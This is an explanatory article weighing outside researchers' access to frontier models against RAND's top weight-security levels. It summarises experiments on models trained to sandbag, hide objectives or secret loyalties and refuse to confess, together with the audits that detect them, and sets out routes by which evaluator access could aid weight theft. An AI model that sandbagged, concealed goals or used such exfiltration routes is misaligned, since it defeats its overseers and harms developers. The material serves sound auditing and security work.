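# Whether outside research access is compatible with the highest security levels for AI model weights

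## What are the highest security levels, and what counts as outside access?

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, and the finished set is stored as a file, often terabytes in size. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only the models' answers, which is why people call these models closed.

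Security specialists want those companies to guard the weights against the most capable states. Safety researchers, and increasingly regulators, want people from outside the company to study the same models in depth, because a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. These demands conflict, since a thief could exploit any access given to a researcher. How much they conflict depends on what "highest security" and "access" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

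### Why a theft is permanent

Making a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report in which the US research organisation RAND (2024) introduced the security levels, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but RAND thinks it might be possible to work that out from the structure of the weights.

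A company can't undo the theft of model weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy runs on the thief's machines and needs nothing from the company. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and regards at least one of the two leaks as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the strongest.

Stealing the weights also lets a thief get around the company's safeguards. Companies use filters to screen what people ask a model and what it answers, but those filters stay on the company's servers. Companies also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards the top security level, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove it. This is done by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little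 further on new examples. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief can run and fine-tune a stolen model immediately, without doing any research of their own.

### Five attackers and five levels

After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop attacks in the class with the same number.

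| Attacker | People | Time and budget | Who this covers | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers after easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
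| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year, up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND's OC5 attacker has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of its OC4 attacker. It has about 1,000 people, whose skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations are years ahead of anything public. They work for years, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, and the state gives them legal cover and lets them intercept communications. The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for the handful they care about most. A company therefore needs SL5 only if its weights are among those few targets. Thiergart expects them to be once models can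 do much of AI research themselves.

The insider in the OC3 row matters for outside research because, on this scale, a visiting researcher with a login is much closer to a disgruntled employee than to a hobbyist hacker, however good the visitor's intentions. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, and SL3 is the first level that must protect against someone with legitimate access.

A company that claims a security level is predicting which attackers would probably fail. RAND's definitions of SL4 and SL5 describe the operations a system should thwart and don't mention locks, cables or visitors. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The SL5 definition is worded more weakly, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

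RAND lists specific security measures separately, in what it calls preliminary benchmarks, which are its estimate of the minimum needed for each level. It asked experts to score some 38 ways of stealing weights by how likely each class of attacker was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of at most 20 percent, and a 5 meant more than 80 percent. RAND then placed the defence against each method at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, gaining leverage over a company through an investment scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so the vetting of investors first appears at SL4. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

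A few entries give the flavour of the upper levels.

- **SL3.** People who work with the weights do so through a software interface that makes copying hard, so that even authorised staff cannot simply read the file. RAND remarks that popular software for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) fails this requirement, because it gives its users the full weights.
- **SL4.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave the protected machines, for instance to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. A clear policy bars third parties from the weights and from the protected machines.
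- **SL5.** The weights live in one of two places. One is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route. The other is a purpose-built, tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no way of outputting the weights.

The SL4 policy excludes third parties, but that does not by itself rule out outside research at SL4. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and accepts that an organisation may reach similar goals by somewhat different means. A company that lets an outsider in has departed from the benchmark, but whether it has dropped below SL4 depends on whether an OC4 attacker would still probably fail under the particular arrangement. It is also unclear how much the policy covers. RAND's SL5 benchmark anticipates that the public will continue to query models, and even that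 other organisations will run them on their own premises, with the models kept inside the sealed devices in both cases. "Access to the weights" therefore cannot mean every kind of contact with the model. Still, the experts who helped draw up the list thought the exclusion belonged in the minimum, and anyone who wants to relax it should explain what would replace it.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It knew of no existing version of the sealed device. A year later, Thiergart put most leading companies between SL2 and SL3, and still listed whether a model could keep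 answering users at SL5 at all as an open question. Any conclusion about outside access at SL5 is therefore partly a guess about technology that did not exist when RAND described it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, call the same weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model. A company might protect its weights at level 4 but its know-how only at level 2. A researcher who learns a training trick and repeats it at a conference, for example, has leaked valuable know-how but not the weights.

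### What an outside researcher can do

An outside researcher is anyone who studies a company's model without being its employee: an academic, an independent evaluator, an auditor, a government tester. The job title says little about the risk. It is more useful to ask what the person can do with the model, and there are roughly five possibilities:

- **Query it:** send inputs and look at the answers.
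- **Read its internals:** see, for example, its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, or the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.
- **Fine-tune it:** train it further on data of the researcher's choosing.
- **Edit it:** change its activations while it runs, or change the weights directly.
- **Hold a copy:** keep the weights on a machine the researcher controls.

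The order is only approximate. OpenAI, for instance, has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data without showing them the activations. The weights can stay where they are in every case except the last, where an outsider holds a copy and the security of the weights depends on that person's machines and habits as much as on the company's.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed scale of access. It addresses a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but gives little indication of what that means in practice. The scale builds on a common distinction between black-box access, where a researcher sees only a model's answers, grey-box access, where they see some of its internals,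 and white-box access, where, in the paper's usage, they see all of its activations and training signals. The paper defines three access levels by combining each of these depths with an amount of information about the model and a length of time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the researcher can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
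| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, including early versions and a version without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch the safety filters off | System prompt, outline of training topics, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on any data; change how it picks its words; see the probabilities behind its answers and the responses of the safety filters | Settings and tools used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
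| AL3 (white-box) | See and change all activations and gradients; fine-tune towards any goal; inspect the safety filters directly | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

(Gradients are the signals that tell the training process which way to move each weight.)

None of the three levels includes a copy of the weights. Even at AL3, the widest, Charnock and colleagues have in mind researchers working on site or through an interface to a model on the developer's servers. In principle, then, the weights never have to leave the developer, and the dispute is over what could leak through the interface or with the visitor. Other writers, however, include the weights themselves in "white-box access", so a demand for white-box access may or may not be a demand for a copy of the weights.

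Nobody designed the access levels (AL) and security levels (SL) to be matched to one another, and only the security levels are defined by the attacker they are meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and think it unlikely to pose significant security risks, given safeguards such as controlled interfaces, hardware enclaves and non-disclosure agreements, but they do not specify an attacker. A non-disclosure agreement is a reasonable defence against a careless evaluator with a reputation to lose, but not against a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the evaluator's laptop. Their judgement may well be right for SL2 or SL3 without settling whether AL2 is compatible with SL5.

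Disclosing the items in the disclosure column also carries some risk. Most of them are know-how, which belongs on the other RAND scale. The AL3 rules for employees' access are an exception, because knowing who can access the weights and how would help someone planning to steal them.

### Three meanings of "enclave"

Proposals to reconcile security with access often place the researcher's work in an "enclave". The word covers three different things.

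A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. RAND includes enclaves in its SL4 benchmark, where the technology is available. The key that decrypts the weights is generated inside the enclave and never leaves it. The enclave runs only code that has been audited and signed beforehand, and that code may output only the model's response. Charnock and colleagues want enclaves for a different purpose, to let evaluators probe a model more deeply without seeing the company's secrets.

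In the draft SL5 standard, a Weight Enclave is an isolated part of a network where the weights are kept and used. It may include many machines, and it may contain chips with hardware enclaves, but the network boundary defines the Weight Enclave.

Access can also mean entering a guarded room or site. One of RAND's options at SL3 is a room where engineers can run any code on the weights, provided that the computers have no outside connection and no storage device goes in or out. At SL5, armed guards protect the area and nobody works there alone. Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and escorts for visitors.

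These arrangements fail in different ways. A hardware enclave fails if the chip has a flaw, a Weight Enclave if too much data crosses its border, and a guarded room if a person carries something out. They also suit different kinds of research. Researchers in the room can try one idea after another, but they have to know in advance what to ask if an auditor must sign their code before the chip will run it.

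### Three questions in one

Asking whether outside access is compatible with the highest security levels combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether access adds any risk of theft. It nearly always does, because each new person, account or interface is one more thing to attack, so it is more useful to ask how much risk each kind of access adds. The second is whether a company can still meet a given level with the access in place. The levels are defined with words like "most" and "likely", which allow for some failure, so a small added risk need not prevent a company from meeting one, though the room for error shrinks as the attacker improves. The third is which research becomes impossible under the conditions needed to maintain the level. A company could admit outsiders and satisfy SL5 while excluding every study that needs more than the model's answers.

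## What can outside researchers learn only with deep access?

A company could protect its weights well by letting outsiders only query its strongest model. How much this would limit research depends on what researchers can learn from the model's answers alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that answers are not enough, and later calls for deeper access regularly cite it.

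Their central point concerns what a query can prove. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor who gets a bad answer has proved that a fault exists, but a thousand good answers don't prove that there is none. Internals can sometimes give better evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not keeping track of the user's politics at all. (A better classifier might still succeed, so this isn't proof either.)

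Casper and colleagues also argued that gradients help auditors search for inputs that break a model, and that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed. They wanted auditors to see training data and documentation too, which they called "outside-the-box" access. But they surveyed techniques and did not compare auditors with different levels of access. Later the same year, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question which auditing methods each level of access makes possible. Experiments since then have answered part of that question, and in those experiments reading a model's internals has worked less well than Casper and colleagues' argument would suggest.

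### Finding hidden behaviour

Researchers usually test this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a game that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that tools for reading activations could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. These results favour deep access, but four teams are a small sample, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

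Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Further training had taught the models not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

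With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools needed no access to the target's internals, and each used a second model to write many varied prompts. One made the target continue raw text (58.0 percent), one made it write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2 percent), and one supplied the opening words of an answer for it to complete (51.6 percent). Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with tougher training against confessing. A tool that pushed activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the targets began admitting to faults they did not have.

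Some of the failures arose partly because the investigator agent used the tools poorly. One set of models argued against AI regulation, and the agent caught this in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features a person can read. The autoencoder's output included features about regulation and government, so the agent asked about policy. Two of the prompting tools did better, at 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

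A later experiment with a much stronger agent gives that hope little support. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, an odd behaviour in it and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. They knew the right answer because they had already run the changed prompt. Some agents could also take five readings of the target model's activations with one of three tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of these agents beat the one that had only the transcript. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The readings usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether the feature caused the behaviour.

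Most of the behaviours in that experiment were simple, such as coding mistakes, and anyone who can query a model could have settled each question by running the changed prompt. Researchers most want access to a model's internals when no such check exists, for example to find out whether the model knew it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for this, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

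*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. Supplying the start of an answer let a weaker model guess the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of three settings. Reading activations generally improved on the baseline, but by less. In an earlier draft, activation tools looked far better on one of the models because narrow training data had left unusually clear traces inside it. The advantage shrank after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Flaws that researchers plant may therefore be easier to detect from inside a model than flaws that arise by accident, in which case these experiments overstate how well white-box methods work.

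The winning methods count as black-box because only text goes in and out, but they need more than a public chat window. A company has to let the researcher write the start of the model's answer or send raw text with no chat format, which it can do without revealing any activations. Holding many ordinary conversations also helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

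How much an auditor can learn from queries alone depends on how rarely the flaw shows. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit small models that predict stroke outcomes from 25 variables. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When they also gave it the weights of two neural networks, its descriptions captured 95.1 percent of the networks' behaviour, up from 94.7 percent. With so few input variables, an auditor can learn most of a model's behaviour through queries.

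Lamerton and Roger built the opposite case, with models that urged users towards violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. Five query techniques detected this 0 percent of the time, even when the auditors knew what kind of user triggered it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique detected it 17 percent of the time on one model. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did pick out the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger did not try activation tools, which might also have worked. But the training data was the most useful evidence the auditors lacked, and a company can show it to them without giving any access to the weights.

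### Telling a missing ability from a hidden one

The case for deep access is much stronger for questions about what a model *can* do. A model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them, or because something in its training makes it hold back, which researchers call sandbagging.

The main experiment is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), run largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, unless the input contained a hidden password. Cedar imitated a much smaller model across many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The red team also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models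 were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy. The probes had flagged Cedar, but they also flagged double negatives, so the team did not trust them over the transcripts.

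In the second phase, the team had 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question, then ran the rest of the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team caught it. They got only two of five right, because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges and wrongly cleared it. When the researchers later trained Oak this way, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

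Fine-tuning gave only two right answers out of five, but it was more useful than that score suggests. Training on one example restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the tasks where they had held back. It did not reliably distinguish sandbaggers from honest models because some honest models improved too. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be does not need that distinction and can use the score after training. The method may work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, since a password lock is probably easier to break. The rules also somewhat favoured methods that use model internals, because the red team could train its models to defeat query-based detection but not probes.

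Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured the same gap in tests of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had answered 70 percent of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly. The best method lowered the score to 26 percent. Five attacks that worked through the prompt, two of which used gradients to construct it, raised the score to 28 percent at most, so an auditor who could only query the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Attacks that changed the activations or weights raised the score to 66 percent, and fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps.

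Fine-tuning attacks have some relevance even to a closed model, whose users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, the success of fine-tuning attacks tracked the success of prompt attacks and usually exceeded it. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

### What each operation is for

These results cover only some of the things a researcher might do to a model. The full range, from shallow to deep, is roughly as follows.

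| Operation | A question that calls for it |
| --- | --- |
| Query the model | Will it help with a cyberattack if the user words the request cleverly? |
| See token probabilities | How likely is a harmful answer that almost never turns up in samples? |
| Read activations | Is there a sign inside the model that it has recognised a test, although it says nothing? |
| Use gradients | Which string of text, perhaps meaningless to a person, most reliably breaks its refusals? |
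| Fine-tune | Does the model lack a dangerous skill, or just not show it? |
| Edit activations or weights | Does an internal feature cause a behaviour, or only accompany it? |
| Hold a copy | Can a researcher repeat the study after the company has retired the model? |

Access to token probabilities mostly saves effort. Charnock and colleagues point out that it lets a researcher directly estimate how a model's performance is distributed, instead of drawing a great many samples. Gradients matter most for finding worst cases, but outsiders already have a workaround. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients on open models and then tried the resulting text on the closed ones.

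Editing a model is the direct way to test whether something inside it causes its behavior. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers audited for bias by altering a model's internal representations and checking whether its decisions changed. They often found substantial bias where tests on inputs and outputs had shown little. A cruder edit worked less well for Taylor and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging. Scores sometimes rose even for models that were not sandbagging.

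### Operating on the weights without holding them

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access allows except the copying. The sandbagging game supports this. The blue team received the raw weights but only ran the models, read activations or trained the models further, all of which they could have done through a sufficiently capable interface on someone else's machines.

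A sufficiently capable interface is hard to build because research on internals often consists of trying something new, and an interface offers only the operations its designers thought of. Casper and colleagues consider designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once an unsolved problem. They also warn that researchers who can operate on the weights without holding a copy might still be able to reconstruct them from some outputs, such as the products of weights and activations. An interface that ran any procedure and returned any result would let a researcher copy the weights piece by piece.

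There are two exceptions, and both concern the researcher's independence from the company. First, replicating a study requires the same model, and companies retire models. A researcher with a copy can return to it in five years, while one with an account depends on the company to keep the model running. Second, a developer that knows an auditor's tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault, and tests run on the developer's own machines are hard to keep secret from it. A company could address the first problem by promising to preserve old models, and a neutral host might address the second, so neither is a strong reason to hand out copies of the newest weights.

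Having a copy of the weights does not allow an auditor to confirm that the model under test is the one the public uses. A company could hand over a slightly different copy as easily as it could connect the auditor to a slightly different model.

### Substitutes for the newest model

If a company refuses even this kind of access to its strongest model, researchers can work on another model, most obviously an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. According to *TamperBench* (2026), the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. Open models work well for developing methods, and the experiments above on unlearning, sandbagging, secret-keeping and hidden behaviour all used them.

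Studying other models can't show whether a particular closed model has a particular fault, such as a backdoor or a hidden loyalty, because these come from that model's own training. General lessons may not carry over either. In the AuditBench experiment, all the main targets came from the same Llama model and had the same 14 behaviours, yet tools that helped with targets trained one way were useless or harmful with targets trained another way. Results that vary that much within one model can't be assumed to hold for a closed model with a different and secret training process. The several months of delay matter most when a dangerous ability is new, because it may then exist only in closed models.

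Companies could instead open up their own older models, which they now often withdraw altogether. These share more with a company's newest model than a competitor's model does, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) explains that access to a whole family of models helps researchers study how abilities grow with scale and so predict the next generation. If open models trail closed ones by only several months, a two-year-old closed model should also be of little value to a thief, although its design might still give away know-how that the company uses today. Old models can't reveal anything that first appeared in later ones. If sandbagging, for instance, emerges only above some level of ability, a search for it in the previous generation would find nothing and give false reassurance about the newest model.

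The remaining substitute still tests the newest model, but the developer runs the tests. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them to be run on the real model and data. This suits questions that an outsider can specify in advance. For example, an auditor could easily request the one-example training that exposed Cedar by supplying the example and asking the developer for the scores before and after.

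Exploratory research is difficult when the developer runs the tests for the outsider. The agent that uncovered the bias against AI regulation first saw an unexpected feature, then thought of a question, then followed up the answer. If a developer had to approve and run every step, this could take weeks, and testing on a mock model wouldn't reveal what is unusual about the real one. The outsider must also trust the developer to run the right test on the right model and to report all of the results. Hardware that issues a signed proof of what code it ran could reduce some of this reliance on trust. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement does little for a reader who doesn't already trust OpenAI.

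## How does outside access make weight theft easier?

RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights ranges from guessing a password to seizing the data centre by military force. Outside access makes no difference to many of them, because a state that can tap the company's cables or send in soldiers doesn't need a researcher's help. But outside researchers do make several methods easier, since a thief could exploit their logins, their code, the copies they hold or their presence on site, or could recruit them. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. An outsider's account can therefore help a thief even if it gives no direct access to the weights.

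### Logins, code and copies

Every researcher with remote access has a login that someone can steal. RAND names third-party auditors, along with employees, as people whose credentials could get an attacker into a company's internal network. Attackers can trick people into giving away their login details, which is called phishing. RAND cites a phishing service that cost $400 a month and could get past the second check many companies require on top of a password. People also expose credentials through carelessness. According to one count RAND quotes, 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contained an unprotected password, key or similar secret.

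An evaluator's login may be more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer's. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the company watches for and blocks users who try to get round the model's safeguards, ask about dangerous subjects or send unusual numbers of queries. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities does all of these things. The company has to either exempt the evaluator's account from the alarms or accept constant false alarms, and both make a thief using the account harder to spot. The benchmark also rules out any separate interface that bypasses monitoring or limits on a sufficiently capable model. Even the most basic access level that Charnock and colleagues propose comes close to such an interface, because the safety filters are switched off. The company can still log everything the evaluator does, but it loses some of its ability to block suspicious use.

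Deeper research often means running the researcher's own code on machines that hold the weights. Even an honest researcher's code can be dangerous, because it relies on packages that strangers wrote. Attackers once slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict software review in its SL4 benchmark, because they depend on so many other packages. Employees use the same platforms, so the risk exists without outsiders, but outsiders increase it if they bring tools that the company has never reviewed, which a new study may require.

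Reviewing the researcher's own code gives only limited protection. In RAND's example, a program that reads out a single weight looks harmless, but someone who runs it enough times can copy all the weights.

Giving the researcher a copy adds the most risk. Companies tend to protect the main copy of sensitive data better than the others, and RAND lists cases where the other copies were stolen or exposed by accident. In one case, a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each one. A company that sends the files to outside labs gives up both controls, because the recipients can make more copies.

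According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The paper classes this as accidental exposure, which fairly describes what Meta intended, but someone had to upload the files.

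The leak is good evidence that approving the recipients gives little protection once each of them holds a copy, because one careless or malicious person is enough to leak the weights. It is almost no evidence about researchers who work on weights that stay on the company's machines, because Meta had given out copies. It also didn't test any high security level, since nobody needed to break in and Meta was not trying to keep LLaMA from a foreign intelligence service.

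### Visitors and recruits

Having researchers work on site lets the company avoid remote logins, but it also puts another person near the machines. RAND describes a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer, and an $80 USB stick that types commands by posing as a keyboard. At the London offices of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank, thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that record keystrokes in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

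A visitor could also bring in such a device without knowing it. RAND expects capable states to be able to access laptops and phones left in hotel rooms, and notes that states often examine devices at airports. Researchers who travel to conferences give states many opportunities to tamper with their devices. The company's own staff also travel, and its cleaners and repairmen already come and go, so visitors add to a risk the site must handle anyway. How much they add depends on how well the company vets and supervises them.

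A state may find it easier to recruit a person than to attack a computer. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing trained agents in jobs among the possible methods, and stresses that a recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign government. The recruiter can choose a story to suit the target. Someone who thinks the company should be more transparent may be told that the weights will be released to the public, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may be told that taking them will slow it down. RAND was writing about employees, but these opinions are not rare among people who choose to audit AI companies from outside. They don't make a researcher disloyal, but a recruiter could exploit them.

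Placing an agent is slower, but RAND points out that a state can use agents it trained years earlier instead of training someone for one particular company. Such an agent could apply to an evaluation organisation as easily as to the AI company itself. A state could also influence the company through an investor. RAND describes an investor who promotes a collaboration with another institution, which then receives legitimate access. A research partnership would serve this purpose well, since the partner's wish to see the model would seem normal.

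Companies can catch recruited insiders when colleagues notice worrying behaviour, but this defence works less well for outsiders. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people around them had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. An outsider's closest colleagues work somewhere else, and may not know what the person has access to or whom to tell at the AI company.

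### Why the evaluator may be the softer target

A thief who wants the weights will look for the least protected organisation with access, which may well be the evaluator. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. Many evaluators would struggle to meet that standard. RAND describes a company at SL3 as having a security team of at least two dozen people, and one at SL4 as having about 100. A university lab or a small non-profit can't hire on that scale.

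*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes hypothetical security failures during remote evaluations and matches each to one of RAND's attacker classes. In one, a moderately skilled criminal (OC2) tricks an evaluator into revealing a login. In another, an evaluator stores credentials where outsiders can find them (OC3). In the third, a state (OC5, the top class) breaks into the evaluation infrastructure, perhaps through software flaws nobody else knows about, and steals the weights. This last theft is possible only if the state can reach the weights, or some way of fetching them, from the systems it has broken into.

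Attacks through a partner are fairly common outside the AI industry. The hackers who stole from the American retailer Target in 2013 first broke into its heating and air conditioning contractor. A group based in China used a subcontractor's credential to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of security clearance forms. AI companies have had smaller lapses of this kind. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor left a folder open to anyone, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. The report found no sign of misuse.

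The 2025 theft of credentials from Salesloft is closer to the risk an AI company faces from a compromised evaluator. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses connected to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Drift read those records using tokens, which are stored credentials that let one program access another without a fresh login. Hurel and colleagues, citing Google's August 2025 account, write that attackers stole the tokens and used them to take large volumes of the businesses' data. Salesloft reported that the attackers were mainly looking for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon cloud accounts.

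The attackers stole genuine credentials from one supplier that many businesses had chosen to trust, so they could reach those businesses without defeating each one's own defences. An evaluator that tests models for several AI companies holds a similar set of credentials, which makes it a more attractive target than its access for any single study would suggest. A state would probably also use an evaluator's account to look for further credentials, as a step towards reaching someone with more access.

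But nobody stole model weights in this case, and Drift's tokens opened records that Drift was supposed to read. An evaluator may not have that kind of access to weights. If its login opens only an interface that returns the model's answers, a thief who steals the login must find another flaw to reach the weights. The damage from a breach at the evaluator therefore depends heavily on what the AI company let the evaluator do.

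### How experts rate each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate this systematically for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from leading AI companies. Participants commented on drafts between workshops, and some of them reviewed the paper in early 2026 along with other specialists.

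The result is a matrix of access types against kinds of harm. A rating of high means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps appreciably, and low that it contributes only a little or indirectly. These are the ratings most relevant to stolen weights:

| What the outsider can reach | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open too long |
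| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues' high rating for reading internals covers both reading activations and reading the weights themselves, which they put in the same row. The theft they describe there is someone taking the weights directly. They borrow their access levels from Charnock and colleagues but, unlike them, include full access to the weights in the widest level. The rating plainly fits a researcher who can open the weight files, but it is much less clear that it fits one who sees a few activations through a controlled interface. This rating alone is therefore not a good enough reason for a company to refuse all access to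 internals.

In the paper, "model theft" also covers more than the theft of weights. For queries, it means collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them. This does not involve taking the weights, and a paying customer can try it too, so one more evaluator adds little risk.

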